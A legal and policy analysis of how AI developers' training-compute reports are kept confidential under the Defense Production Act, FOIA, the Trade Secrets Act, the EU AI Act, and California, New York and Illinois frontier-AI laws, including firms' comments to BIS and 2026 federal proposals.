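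Some supporters of the rule hoped it would lead to further regulation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, told BIS that the information might be crucial for being able "to prevent or halt dangerous AI development". It recommended that BIS use the reports to update its thresholds regularly and ask who in each company could shut down a dangerous project, and on what criteria. The Center for AI Policy argued that reporting alone would not make companies behave responsibly, and called for required safety measures or clearer legal liability. A developer that read these comments had good reason to see compute reports as a step toward stricter rules.

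Crossing 10^26 operations would have exposed a firm to BIS's questions. A firm afraid of regulation would therefore care much more about whether its run crossed that threshold than about whether BIS recorded it as 2 × 10^26 or 5 × 10^26. A firm afraid of competitors would care more about the exact figure and the date, which a rival could use. But the exact figure would also have mattered to a firm afraid of regulation if BIS had later added a higher threshold with stricter duties.

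### What firms asked BIS to change

The comments that companies and trade associations sent to BIS in 2024 are the most direct evidence of what they disliked about reporting. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of quarterly, and wanted more time to answer questions, some changes to definitions, and secure handling of its answers. OpenAI went a bit further and asked BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security and use it for a single stated purpose.

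The table lists the main requests and the cost that each would mostly reduce. The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone obtain federal records on request unless an exemption applies.

| Request to BIS | Who made it | Cost it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Reports once or twice a year | Anthropic, SIIA, CCIA, U.S. Chamber of Commerce (once only) | Paperwork burden |
| More time to answer questions | Anthropic, CCIA | Paperwork burden |
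| A consistent method for counting compute | SIIA, CCIA | Paperwork burden |
| Secure handling and storage | Anthropic, SIIA, CCIA, U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Leak loss |
| Exemption from FOIA, or clarity about it | SIIA, CCIA, U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Leak loss |
| Questions limited to national defense or security | OpenAI, SIIA | Regulatory exposure and paperwork burden |
| Use of the data for one purpose only | OpenAI | Regulatory exposure |
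| Less focus on whether a firm would "pause" development | SIIA | Regulatory exposure |

Some of these requests would address more than one concern. If firms reported less often, BIS would also hold fewer up-to-date plans that could leak. A FOIA exemption would keep a report from competitors and also from journalists and campaigners who might use it to press for regulation.

The most specific requests concerned security. SIIA objected to e-mail because anyone who broke into an inbox could find both an encrypted attachment and the separate message with its password. It proposed a secure portal like the one the US cybersecurity agency CISA uses to collect statements from software suppliers, and wanted the data kept in an isolated system. CCIA also wanted something safer than e-mail, and the Center for AI Policy, which had no compute figures of its own to protect, suggested an encrypted file-sharing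 platform.

These requests do not prove that firms were afraid of competitors in particular. None of the three trade associations mentioned a rival AI developer obtaining a report. SIIA wrote of a "malicious actor", which suggests a criminal or a foreign government, while CCIA referred to "proprietary information with potential security implications". BIS had also invited comments on the reporting schedule, on collection and storage, and on the thresholds, so a respondent that asked for secure storage may only have been responding to that invitation.

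OpenAI wasn't answering any of those three questions when it asked for limits on how BIS used the data, so the request is better evidence of what worried OpenAI itself. A purpose limit restrains the government but does not stop a hacker or an official who changes jobs, so OpenAI would have had little reason to ask for one if it had feared only a leak.

The limit would still have left BIS considerable freedom. OpenAI wanted the data used only to ensure and verify "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", which, according to the Center for AI Policy, was already the aim of the proposed rule. A regulator could cite that purpose to justify new safety requirements, so the limit would have protected OpenAI more against unrelated uses, such as an antitrust case, than against safety regulation.

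SIIA also asked for changes that only make sense if firms worried about how the government would judge their answers. It wanted BIS to ask whether a developer had the right safety measures and to put less weight on a "pause" in development or deployment. It also wanted the questions to reflect that outside evaluators usually cannot decide whether a model is suitable for release. A confidentiality guarantee would not have met these concerns, because the official reading the answers could still have drawn conclusions from them.

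### Reasons to doubt the stated motives

Public comments on a proposed rule are a form of lobbying, so firms choose arguments they expect to sway the agency. They can complain about paperwork without embarrassment, which may be why the associations emphasize it so much, though it is the smallest of the three burdens. A firm that feared safety regulation would probably not say so while telling the public that it took safety seriously. The rule would have applied to no more than 15 companies, so most of SIIA's nearly 400 members would never have had to file.

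BIS also allowed anyone to submit a confidential version of a comment alongside the public one. A company could therefore have told the agency privately what a competitor would learn from its reports, without this appearing in the public docket.

Another possible explanation is that firms use the sensitivity of compute data as an excuse to avoid oversight. MIRI accepted that the data were extremely sensitive but argued that this "should not be used as a reason to allow insufficient reporting or oversight". It proposed several levels of confidentiality, with the strictest protection for algorithmic secrets, the location of model weights and cybersecurity details. It wanted evaluation results shared with selected agencies or trusted partners, and thought general information needed less protection. It did not say which level would apply to training compute. A firm that refused to report even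 under such a system would find it harder to blame the risk of leaks.

Developers are similarly secretive about their training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, argue that developers became more secretive both to gain a competitive advantage and to avoid liability. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of this data, but as of March 2026 OpenAI, Google and xAI had not. Smaller open-source teams had, so the work involved was evidently not the obstacle. The case does not show which motive mattered more, because both competitors and copyright holders can read a public summary.

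The trade associations' requests to BIS are some evidence that firms don't keep compute secret just to avoid oversight. None of the three associations asked BIS to drop compute from its reports, and two of them, SIIA and CCIA, recommended a method for counting it. The method was developed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon. Firms that only wanted to hide the figure from the government would probably not have helped it measure compute more consistently. But the counting method also determines which runs cross the threshold, so firms had an interest in writing it themselves.

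Firms advertise their clusters but not the compute of individual training runs. This is stronger evidence that they are thinking about competitors, because a company worried mainly about regulators would have reason to be discreet about both. Clusters are also harder to hide, however, and they help to impress investors. Fear of competitors still seems the better explanation for why firms do not publish the compute of their training runs, but it may not explain why a firm would resist reporting that figure to the government.

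### Observations that would separate the motives

The most useful evidence would be whether firms willingly tell a government in private what they refuse to publish. OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to share further technical details of GPT-4 with outside parties who could advise it on how much to disclose. It was therefore willing to share some secrets, but it would have chosen the recipients, and they would have had no power over it. Leading AI companies had also promised to share some safety information with the US and other governments before BIS proposed its rule. Bullock notes that under such promises companies share whatever information they want, whenever they want, so the promises are weak evidence about compute. The January 2024 survey cannot settle the question either, because the law compelled companies to respond.

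Starting a risky training run just after filing a quarterly report would be suspicious, but it would not show whether a firm feared regulation or competitors. MIRI worried that developers might time runs this way, and suggested that unexpected runs should be reported promptly. The government might not learn of such a run for up to three months, and until then it could neither act on the plan nor leak it to competitors.

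Several other observations would be more informative:

- **Who receives the report.** If a firm gave its compute figures to a government testing institute but withheld them from an agency with enforcement powers, and both protected the data equally well, regulatory exposure would be the likelier reason.
- **Exact figures or ranges.** A firm worried about competitors should be happy to report that a run used "between 10^26 and 10^27 operations", because a rival would learn little from it. The range would not help a firm that was afraid of being regulated, since it would still show that the run had crossed the threshold.
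- **The age of the figure.** Old figures are worth less to competitors, so a firm that published them after a few years would probably have been guarding against rivals. The opposite inference is weaker. Outsiders still rely on secondhand reports for GPT-4's compute more than three years after its release, but OpenAI may simply see nothing to gain from publishing the figure.
- **The response to better protection.** Suppose that BIS introduced a secure portal and an explicit FOIA exemption, and firms began to report more fully. That would point to leak loss. If they kept their runs just under the threshold even so, as some European companies keep their headcount just under legal limits, leaks were probably not their main concern.
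- **The response to limits on use.** A law could bar the government from using compute reports against the firms that filed them, without making the reports any more secure. Firms that became more willing to report under such a law would have been worried about the government itself.

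## What the Defense Production Act promises about confidentiality

BIS's promise to keep compute reports confidential rests on one sentence that Congress wrote in 1950. That sentence, Section 705(d) of the DPA, appears in the U.S. Code under *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. It protects information that the President deems confidential or that the firm supplying it asks to keep confidential. Nobody may publish or disclose such information unless the President determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". Anyone who willfully breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

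### What the clause covers

The protection applies only to information "obtained under this section", meaning under the government's power to demand information for DPA purposes. In 2003 Congress made clear that this power includes studies of industry, so answers to a BIS survey are covered. A compute figure that a firm volunteers to a government testing institute under a separate agreement probably isn't covered, and the institute would have to rely on other laws to keep it secret.

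Firms that answer a BIS survey do not have to request confidentiality, because BIS based its commitment in the Federal Register on an existing regulation, 15 CFR 702.3, that covers every submission. A firm would still be wise to request it. If the firm relied on the regulation alone, a later administration could argue that it no longer deemed the information confidential. A request would be harder to get around, because officials would need a finding about national defense before they could release anything.

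The firm does not have to justify its request either. BIS did require this of people commenting on the proposed rule, who had to explain why any part of a comment should be confidential and cite a specific legal authority.

Section 705(d) limits what people may reveal, but not what officials do with the information inside the government, and it sets no standard for storing it. If a hacker broke into the BIS inbox that worried SIIA, probably nobody in the government would have committed an offense under the clause, because no official would have disclosed anything.

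It is also unclear whether BIS could publish totals. Totals usually conceal individual firms' figures because they combine many firms, but BIS expected at most 15 companies to report. Suppose three developers each reported one training run and BIS published a combined total of 1.2 × 10^27 operations. A developer whose own run took 5 × 10^26 would know that its two rivals had used 7 × 10^26 between them. If only two developers had reported, each could calculate the other's figure exactly.

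The exception for national defense is broad. The DPA's definition of national defense, which BIS quoted in its proposal, includes energy production, homeland security, space and "any directly related activity". Congress did not require the President to warn the firm, explain the decision, or limit the release to people who need the information. But the President must find that secrecy harms national defense, which is a higher bar than finding that disclosure would be useful. Publishing a developer's training compute would hardly meet it, since foreign rivals would see the figure too. The President might more plausibly use the exception to share a report with an allied government or a military contractor.

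A senior Commerce official might be able to make the finding in the President's place. Commerce collects information under Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed in 2012, and the order also delegates most of the President's other general powers under the DPA to the heads of agencies.

### Penalties for leaking and for refusing to report

Until 1992, the DPA set a maximum fine of $10,000 for an official who leaked a firm's information and $1,000 for a firm that refused to provide it. Both offenses also carried up to a year in prison. Congress then raised the maximum fine for refusing to $10,000, so the maximum penalties are now the same.

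The maximum fines are probably higher than those stated in the DPA. For an offense that carries up to a year in prison, a general federal sentencing law allows courts to fine an individual up to $100,000 and an organization up to $200,000, unless Congress has exempted that offense. It also allows a fine of up to twice the offender's gain or the victim's loss. That fine could be very large if a developer lost its lead because of a leaked training plan, although a judge may decline to use this method if the loss is too complicated to calculate.

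The government can enforce a firm's duty to report much more easily than a firm can enforce the government's duty of confidentiality. The government can issue a subpoena, which a court can enforce by punishing the firm for contempt, and it can seek an injunction without posting a bond. The firm has no comparable power over an official who leaks its information to a competitor. Congress also gave the Attorney General control of all litigation under the DPA, so if an executive branch official leaks a report, the executive branch decides whether to prosecute.

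A prosecutor would also have to identify the official and prove that the leak was willful. This would be especially hard for training compute, because an official can pass it on in conversation as a single number.

### Freedom of information requests and trade secrets

The trade associations that commented on the rule wanted a FOIA exemption, or at least clarity about one. Firms probably had two exemptions already.

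Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, if that statute leaves the agency no choice about withholding it, sets particular criteria for withholding, or names particular types of information to withhold. Section 705(d) appears to qualify if a firm has asked for confidentiality, because BIS must then withhold the report unless the President makes a specific finding. The argument is weaker if BIS has only deemed the report confidential, because accepting it would let an agency exempt files from FOIA at will. A firm therefore has another reason to request confidentiality.

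In 2009 Congress required any later statute to cite Exemption 3 expressly to qualify under it. The requirement doesn't apply to Section 705(d), which is older, but a new confidentiality clause for compute reports would need the citation to qualify.

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. The Supreme Court made it easier to use in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much money each store received through the food stamp program. Lower courts ordered the department to release the figures because the evidence did not show that disclosure would cause the stores substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to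 the government under an assurance of privacy.

Compute reports fit this description well. Developers of closed models keep the compute of their training runs private, and BIS has given an assurance of confidentiality. Before 2019, withholding a compute figure would have required showing that a rival could use it to do the developer substantial harm, which would be difficult for a run completed years earlier. The exemption still would not cover the size or location of a cluster that the firm has advertised.

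Exemption 4 is less secure than the 2019 decision suggests because Congress amended FOIA in 2016. An agency may now withhold information only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if the law forbids disclosure. In Seife v. FDA (2022), a federal appeals court in New York interpreted the harm requirement as harm to the submitter's commercial or financial interests, which brings back part of the old test. A developer with an old compute figure would therefore do better to rely on Exemption 3, which the 2016 requirement does not cover.

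A FOIA exemption allows an agency to withhold a record but does not forbid the agency to release it. That prohibition comes from section 705(d) and from the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905), which makes it a crime for federal officers and employees to reveal trade secrets and certain other business information that they learn in their work, unless another law authorizes the disclosure. Offenders face a fine and up to a year in prison, and must lose their jobs. Section 705(d) does not provide for dismissal, which officials may fear more than a rare prosecution. But it applies to "any person", including contractors, whom the Trade Secrets Act largely leaves out.

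### Cases the clause leaves open

Section 705(d) forbids disclosure without specifying to whom, which matters because BIS might want to share a compute report with another federal agency. From 1953 to 1992, the section had a second paragraph about the records of the Office of Price Stabilization, which ran price controls during the Korean War. For those records alone, Congress prohibited disclosure "either to the public or to another Federal agency", except to Congress and the Department of Justice. Congress deleted the paragraph in 1992, presumably because the records were about 40 years old.

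The deleted paragraph supports arguments on both sides. In it, Congress expressly prohibited sharing between agencies only for price-control records, which suggests that the general rule permits agencies to share other records. But Congress also treated giving records to another agency as a form of disclosure, which the general rule prohibits.

The DPA probably allows agencies to share reports with one another for the Act's own purposes. Section 705(a) lets the government demand information only after making sure that no federal agency already has adequate data, a requirement that would make little sense if agencies could never share what they collected. BIS also conducts its surveys at the request of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, NASA and others, and sometimes adds questions to suit them. BIS would find it harder to defend sending a report to antitrust officials,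 whose work has little to do with the DPA.

A congressional committee might also demand the reports. Congress made an exception for itself in the price-control paragraph but not in the general rule, so BIS could argue that it must refuse unless the President makes a finding. Committees tend to argue that a confidentiality law does not restrict Congress unless it expressly mentions Congress. BIS could not rely on FOIA exemptions, which give agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress. If BIS handed over a report and a member read a figure from it aloud at a hearing, the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause would protect that member from prosecution.

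BIS could hire a contractor to store or analyze the reports. It would presumably argue that a contractor working on its behalf is not an outsider, so giving it the data is not a disclosure. A contractor who then passed a figure to a competitor would break section 705(d). Congress did not require BIS to tell firms which contractors it uses, and did not bar it from hiring contractors that also work for AI developers. An analyst at BIS could also process one developer's report with a commercial AI system run by its rival.

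Section 705(d) does not prevent the government from using a compute report to justify a new rule. BIS listed "making policy decisions" among its reasons for wanting the information. An agency that proposes a rule must usually publish the main data behind it so that the public can comment. BIS could not lawfully publish one developer's figures without a presidential finding, but it could describe the general pattern or cite outside estimates such as Epoch AI's. Section 705(d) therefore offers little protection against the risk OpenAI tried to limit when it asked BIS to use the data for a single purpose.

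In a lawsuit between two developers, a court might order BIS to produce a report, even though section 705(d) makes no exception for courts. In Baldrige v. Shapiro (1982), the Supreme Court held that parties to a lawsuit could not obtain raw census data, but Congress had protected that data much more strictly, limiting both its use and who may see it. A judge might let only the parties' lawyers see a compute report. A rival could also demand the developer's own records, because section 705(d) covers the report that BIS obtained, not the logs used to prepare it.

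A firm harmed by a leak would struggle to recover its losses from the government, because section 705(d) provides only criminal penalties. In Chrysler Corp. v. Brown (1979), the Supreme Court held that companies cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act, another criminal law, and courts would probably read section 705(d) the same way.

The Court did allow companies to challenge an agency's decision to release their information. Under a 1987 executive order, before an agency answers a FOIA request by releasing information that a company has marked as confidential, it normally notifies the company so that the company has time to go to court. Notice and the right to sue don't help once an official has leaked the information.

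A developer's best claim for money might be constitutional. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co. (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses them after promising not to. Monsanto had such a claim for pesticide data it submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law guaranteed confidentiality, but not for data it submitted before or after. BIS's assurance could support a similar claim if the compute figure is a trade secret and the government authorized the disclosure. If an official leaked the figure against orders, the developer would probably have to sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which has many exceptions. The developer could also sue a rival that used the figure if it could prove where the rival got it.

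### What happens when the DPA expires

Congress has to keep renewing section 705(d), because section 705 is not one of the DPA's four permanent sections. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950 and at least two lapses in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025.

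Congress ended the 2025 lapse by extending the DPA to January 30, 2026, and then extended it again to September 30. President Trump signed a temporary funding law on September 2, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). That law extends the DPA to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026).

Congress will probably renew the DPA again in whatever year-end funding law it passes. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), a law firm's forecast from late October, suggested Congress might agree on full-year funding, pass another temporary measure lasting into January or March 2027, or combine the two. None of these would necessarily give developers long-term certainty about section 705(d).

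The DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688) would extend the DPA to September 30, 2031. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April, but the Senate had no companion bill by August 13. The bill would raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000 both for refusing to report and for breaching confidentiality. This would change little for an individual because of the general sentencing law.

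The bill would slightly widen the national-defense exception by adding public health emergency preparedness and response to the DPA's definition of national defense. The Congressional Research Service describes no change to the ban on disclosure itself and no new rule about sharing reports between agencies. The bill would make the question of sharing more pressing, however, because it would create an interagency subcommittee on emerging technology to consider artificial intelligence, among other fields, and the members would have an obvious interest in compute reports.

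It is unclear whether section 705(d) would protect existing reports during a lapse. Under section 706, the government may prosecute an offense after the DPA expires if it was committed before then. An official who leaked a report in August 2025 could therefore have faced charges during the lapse that October, but one who leaked it in mid-October could have argued that no prohibition was in force, and Congress could not make the leak a crime retroactively by renewing the DPA.

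The strongest reply is that section 705(a) lets the government demand information while the DPA is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". It would be odd for Congress to let officials continue collecting information for those two years without any duty to keep it confidential.

Two federal appeals courts faced a similar problem after the Export Administration Act lapsed in 1994. A Florida newspaper and a nuclear nonproliferation group each used FOIA to request export licensing records from the Commerce Department. The courts ruled in 2001 and 2003 that the department could withhold the records under Exemption 3, even though the act's confidentiality clause had expired for a time. They relied partly on Congress having since revived the act. The analogy with the DPA is imperfect, because presidents had kept the export rules going under emergency powers. The courts were also deciding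 only whether the department could withhold records, not whether an official could go to prison for leaking them.

Compute reports would keep some protection if the DPA lapsed. Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act do not depend on the DPA, and a developer could still cite the assurance it received from BIS when it submitted the report. The developer would be most exposed to a leak by a contractor, since the Trade Secrets Act mostly covers federal employees.

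### The answers to the 2024 survey

President Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 should not have affected the confidentiality of companies' answers to the January 2024 survey, because that protection comes from the DPA and not from the order. BIS does not appear to have disclosed how many companies responded, which other agencies saw their answers, or whether it still has them. It probably does, because federal agencies may not destroy records whenever they like.

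The compute figures in those answers have probably lost most of their value to competitors. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run of January 2024 would be about a hundredth the size of the largest in December 2026. Details of how companies protected their model weights may have lost less value, but they would interest a thief more than a rival developer.

If BIS sends out another survey, developers will want to know who read their answers to the last one. BIS could publish a list of the agencies and contractors that had access, and the list would not reveal anything the companies reported.

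## Confidentiality in state laws, European law and the 2026 federal proposals

AI developers currently have no DPA survey to answer, so the confidentiality promises that matter to them come from other laws. The European Union requires developers to record how much compute they use in training and give regulators the figure on request. California, New York and Illinois use a compute threshold to decide which developers their laws cover, but none requires a developer to state how much compute it used. The federal orders and bills of 2026 mostly concern safety tests and incidents, and published accounts of them mention no promise of confidentiality.

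### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. If training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold BIS proposed, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the developer must then notify the Commission, even if the model is open-source. The deadline is two weeks after the developer crosses the threshold or learns that it will. Developers plan their compute in advance, so the Commission may learn of a training run before it ends. The notice must show that the model meets the threshold, which in practice requires an estimate of its compute.

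A developer must also keep technical documentation and send it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Annex XI of the Act requires this documentation to include the number of operations, the training time and the energy used (European Parliament and Council, 2024). Training time makes the compute figure more revealing, because the two together allow an estimate of how many chips the developer used. If a run took 5 × 10^26 operations over 60 days, its chips performed about 10^20 operations per second on average, equivalent to roughly 160,000 H100 chips running at 30% of their theoretical speed.

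The documentation duty applies to much smaller models. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 operations as a guide to whether a model that generates text, speech, images or video is general-purpose. AI21 Labs used 6 × 10^23 operations for its flagship model in 2024 and stopped publishing its compute after that year. If it offered a similar new model in Europe, it would have to calculate that figure again for regulators, unless the model qualified for the open-source exemption.

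Companies that build products on a model receive separate documents. These omit training compute but are supposed to include the number of parameters, which a rival might otherwise try to infer from compute. The Act makes the duty to supply these documents subject to trade secret protection, so a developer can presumably withhold the parameter count from a customer that is also a competitor.

The confidentiality duty is in Article 78 of the EU AI Act. The European Commission's page *Recital 167*, from the Act's preamble, explains that everyone involved in applying the Act should respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work and protect trade secrets in particular. This duty is broader than section 705(d), which covers only information that the government obtains under its DPA powers. A figure that a developer mentioned to the AI Office in an informal meeting would apparently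 have the same protection as one in a formal report.

A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) makes the opposite criticism of Article 78. It argues that regulators may disclose information only where "strictly necessary", which the Act does not define, while companies can obstruct access by claiming trade secrets with little evidence. The post appeared a year before the Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so its criticism is a prediction about how those rules will work. The criticism is also less convincing for compute than for other secrets. Annex XI explicitly lists compute, and the Act provides for the AI Office to receive trade secrets, so a developer could not cite trade secrecy to withhold the figure.

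Members of the public can request the Commission's documents under a separate 2001 regulation. The Commission must refuse if releasing a document would harm a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest favors disclosure. FOIA's exemption for confidential business information has no such exception. In principle, a journalist therefore has a slightly better chance of obtaining a compute figure from the Commission than from a US agency, although the Commission would probably resist.

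The AI Act sets no penalty for individual officials who leak. Commission staff face discipline under the EU's staff rules, which continue to bind them after they leave, and national officials are subject to national law. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or giving misleading answers to a formal request. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, compared with the $10,000 fine in the DPA.

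The AI Office can also do more with a report than BIS could have done under its proposed rule. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the Office's powers to request documentation, run evaluations and demand corrective steps. A firm that fears regulation therefore has more reason to worry about reporting compute in Europe. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a Code of Practice that the Commission has assessed as adequate or by another method, but the required documentation includes compute either way.

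The Commission first used these powers in August 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that it had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia about safety, security and how they train their models. The requests may have covered compute, but neither that article nor Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that they did. According to Nemko Digital, a company that sells compliance services, the Commission did not name the recipients, so competitors could not tell from the announcement which companies had received requests.

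### Three state laws that do not ask for the figure

SB 53, California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Developers therefore can't count the stages of training separately, a point BIS left unclear in its proposed rule. New York and Illinois use almost the same wording.

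When a developer releases such a model in California, it must publish a transparency report with the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and similar details. The report need not include the model's compute. A rival may infer from the report that the model took more than 10^26 operations, but only at release, when the rival could test the model anyway.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally. They could include compute in these summaries but are not required to.

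California allows developers to redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, along with details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. They have no such right to redact the private summaries, which California instead protects by exempting them from its public records law and limiting access to officials with a specific need to know.

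The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers the same right to redact but gives the state more freedom to share what it receives. The state's new AI office, within the Department of Financial Services, may send incident reports and internal risk summaries to other government bodies, and "may consider" the risk to trade secrets when it does. California and Illinois officials must "strongly consider" that risk before they pass on an incident report. New York also extends its public records exemption to reports that the office shares, but a state cannot exempt a document from federal law, so a report sent to a federal agency would need an exemption under FOIA to stay confidential.

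SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, adds outside audits from 2028. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of published documents, while the state may receive only a redacted audit report. The auditor could therefore know more about a developer's training than the state does. To check whether the developer had published a report for every model above the threshold, the auditor would presumably need to know how much compute each model took.

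Developers may require auditors to work on the premises and stop them from copying documents or taking notes, but an auditor could still remember a single number. The law prevents the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, but does not stop an auditor from working for two rival developers. If an auditor leaked the number, the developer would have to rely on its contract or on general trade secret law.

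A compute figure would have the least protection if New York or Illinois began to ask for one. Both states require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop or offer a frontier model there. The statement must name the developer's owners, offices and contacts and include any other information the agency requires, so an agency could ask for training compute without new legislation. The two laws exempt incident reports and internal risk assessments from public records requests, and Illinois also exempts audit papers, but neither law's exemptions mention disclosure statements. To keep its figure confidential, a developer would have to argue that it qualified for the state's general trade secret exemption.

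Both states will also publish a list of the large developers that have filed. Rivals would learn nothing from seeing OpenAI on the list. But a large company that nobody suspected of training a frontier model might have to file when it started work in either state, and its rivals could learn about the project months before the release.

California and Illinois protect employees who warn the state that their company is breaking the law. An employee could report, for example, that a developer had understated its compute to stay below 10^26 operations. California exempts these reports from public records requests. Illinois tried to do the same, but its exemption refers to employee reports "made under Section 30", which has nothing to do with employees, instead of Section 20, which contains the whistleblower rules. A court would probably treat this as a drafting mistake, but a developer cannot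 be sure that the reports are exempt.

No state AI law makes it an offense for an official to disclose a developer's information. The federal Trade Secrets Act mostly covers federal employees, so it generally would not apply to state officials. An official who sold a compute figure to a rival could still be guilty of trade secret theft, a federal crime that applies to everyone, but one who accidentally revealed the figure in conversation probably would not be.

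| Question | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer state its training compute? | Yes | No | No, but the state could add the question | No, but the state could add the question |
| Who receives reports? | AI Office, and national authorities on request | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
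| What may the developer redact? | Not the compute figure | Trade secrets and security details in published documents | Trade secrets and security details in published documents | Trade secrets and security details in published documents, including audit reports |
| Who else may see reports? | Independent experts appointed by the Commission | Legislature, governor, federal government and state agencies, for incident and employee reports | Other government bodies, at the office's discretion | Legislature, governor, federal government and state agencies, for incident reports; auditors see the developer's own records |
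| What is the penalty for an official who discloses? | None in the Act; EU staff rules or national law apply | None in the Act | None in the Act | None in the Act |

### Federal orders and bills

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) explains that the order created a classified benchmarking process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models could join a voluntary scheme that gives the government access 30 days before release. The law firm's summary does not mention a duty to report compute or a promise of confidentiality.

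Section 705(d) probably would not protect a compute figure that a developer volunteered under this scheme. Classifying the benchmarks protects the government's tests, but not necessarily what a developer reveals while taking them. FOIA's business exemption and the Trade Secrets Act would still apply.

Developers also had a recent reason to fear the government itself. On June 12, federal officials ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, after concerns that users could bypass the models' safety features. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted most of the restrictions on June 30 but still limited the use of one model, Mythos 5, by organizations outside the United States. The order did not concern compute, and a promise of confidentiality would not have prevented it.

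The White House accord of September 29 is voluntary too. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, includes it among the industry-led safeguards the administration has favored. Neither his overview nor Baker Botts' earlier account mentions confidentiality. A developer that hired an auditor under the accord would presumably protect its secrets by contract.

Jay Clayton spoke of mandatory incident reports, but they do not appear to have become a binding federal duty in October. Tam, writing after the accord, lists incident reporting among the requirements proposed in Congress but not yet enacted. Even if enacted, such a duty would require a developer to report a failure, and compute would come up only if the agency considered it relevant to the cause.

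Anthropic gave members of Congress its own draft bill in October. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department, and outside evaluators would review them regularly. The evaluators would have 72 hours to tell Commerce about certain imminent dangers. Anthropic based the bill on its June policy framework, which would cover only companies that develop very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion.

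Neither Baker Botts nor CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* mentions any confidentiality terms in Anthropic's draft bill. Both describe tight limits on the government's power. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that a catastrophe was foreseeable and imminent, with damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. No other agency could suspend a model. This is some evidence that Anthropic worries more about government intervention than about leaks. But Anthropic may have left details such as confidentiality for later drafts, and reporters tend to focus on the power to block models.

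The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If it replaced the states' reporting duties without adding its own confidentiality clause, developers would lose explicit exemptions from public records requests and have to rely on general federal law.

The FRONTIER Act, which competes with Anthropic's bill, is still under revision, and it is unclear how it would protect what developers submit. Charlie Bullock considers Anthropic's version weaker, according to CNA, but he was comparing the bills' safety requirements. It is also unclear how submissions would be protected under a proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in October, in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, that this proposal would make firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models.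 Competitors might value that information more than a compute total, since it could show which parts of research a rival had automated.

### Whether forced disclosure takes property

Developers might also have a constitutional claim that does not depend on any confidentiality clause in these laws. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, and the Supreme Court held in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co. (1984) that trade secrets can count as private property.

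Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data before it could sell its pesticides. In 1978 Congress allowed the agency to publish much of this data and to use one company's data when considering a rival's application. The Supreme Court held that Monsanto had a claim only for data it had submitted under a promise of confidentiality, because only then could it reasonably have expected secrecy. After 1978 Monsanto knew the terms and accepted them in return for permission to sell.

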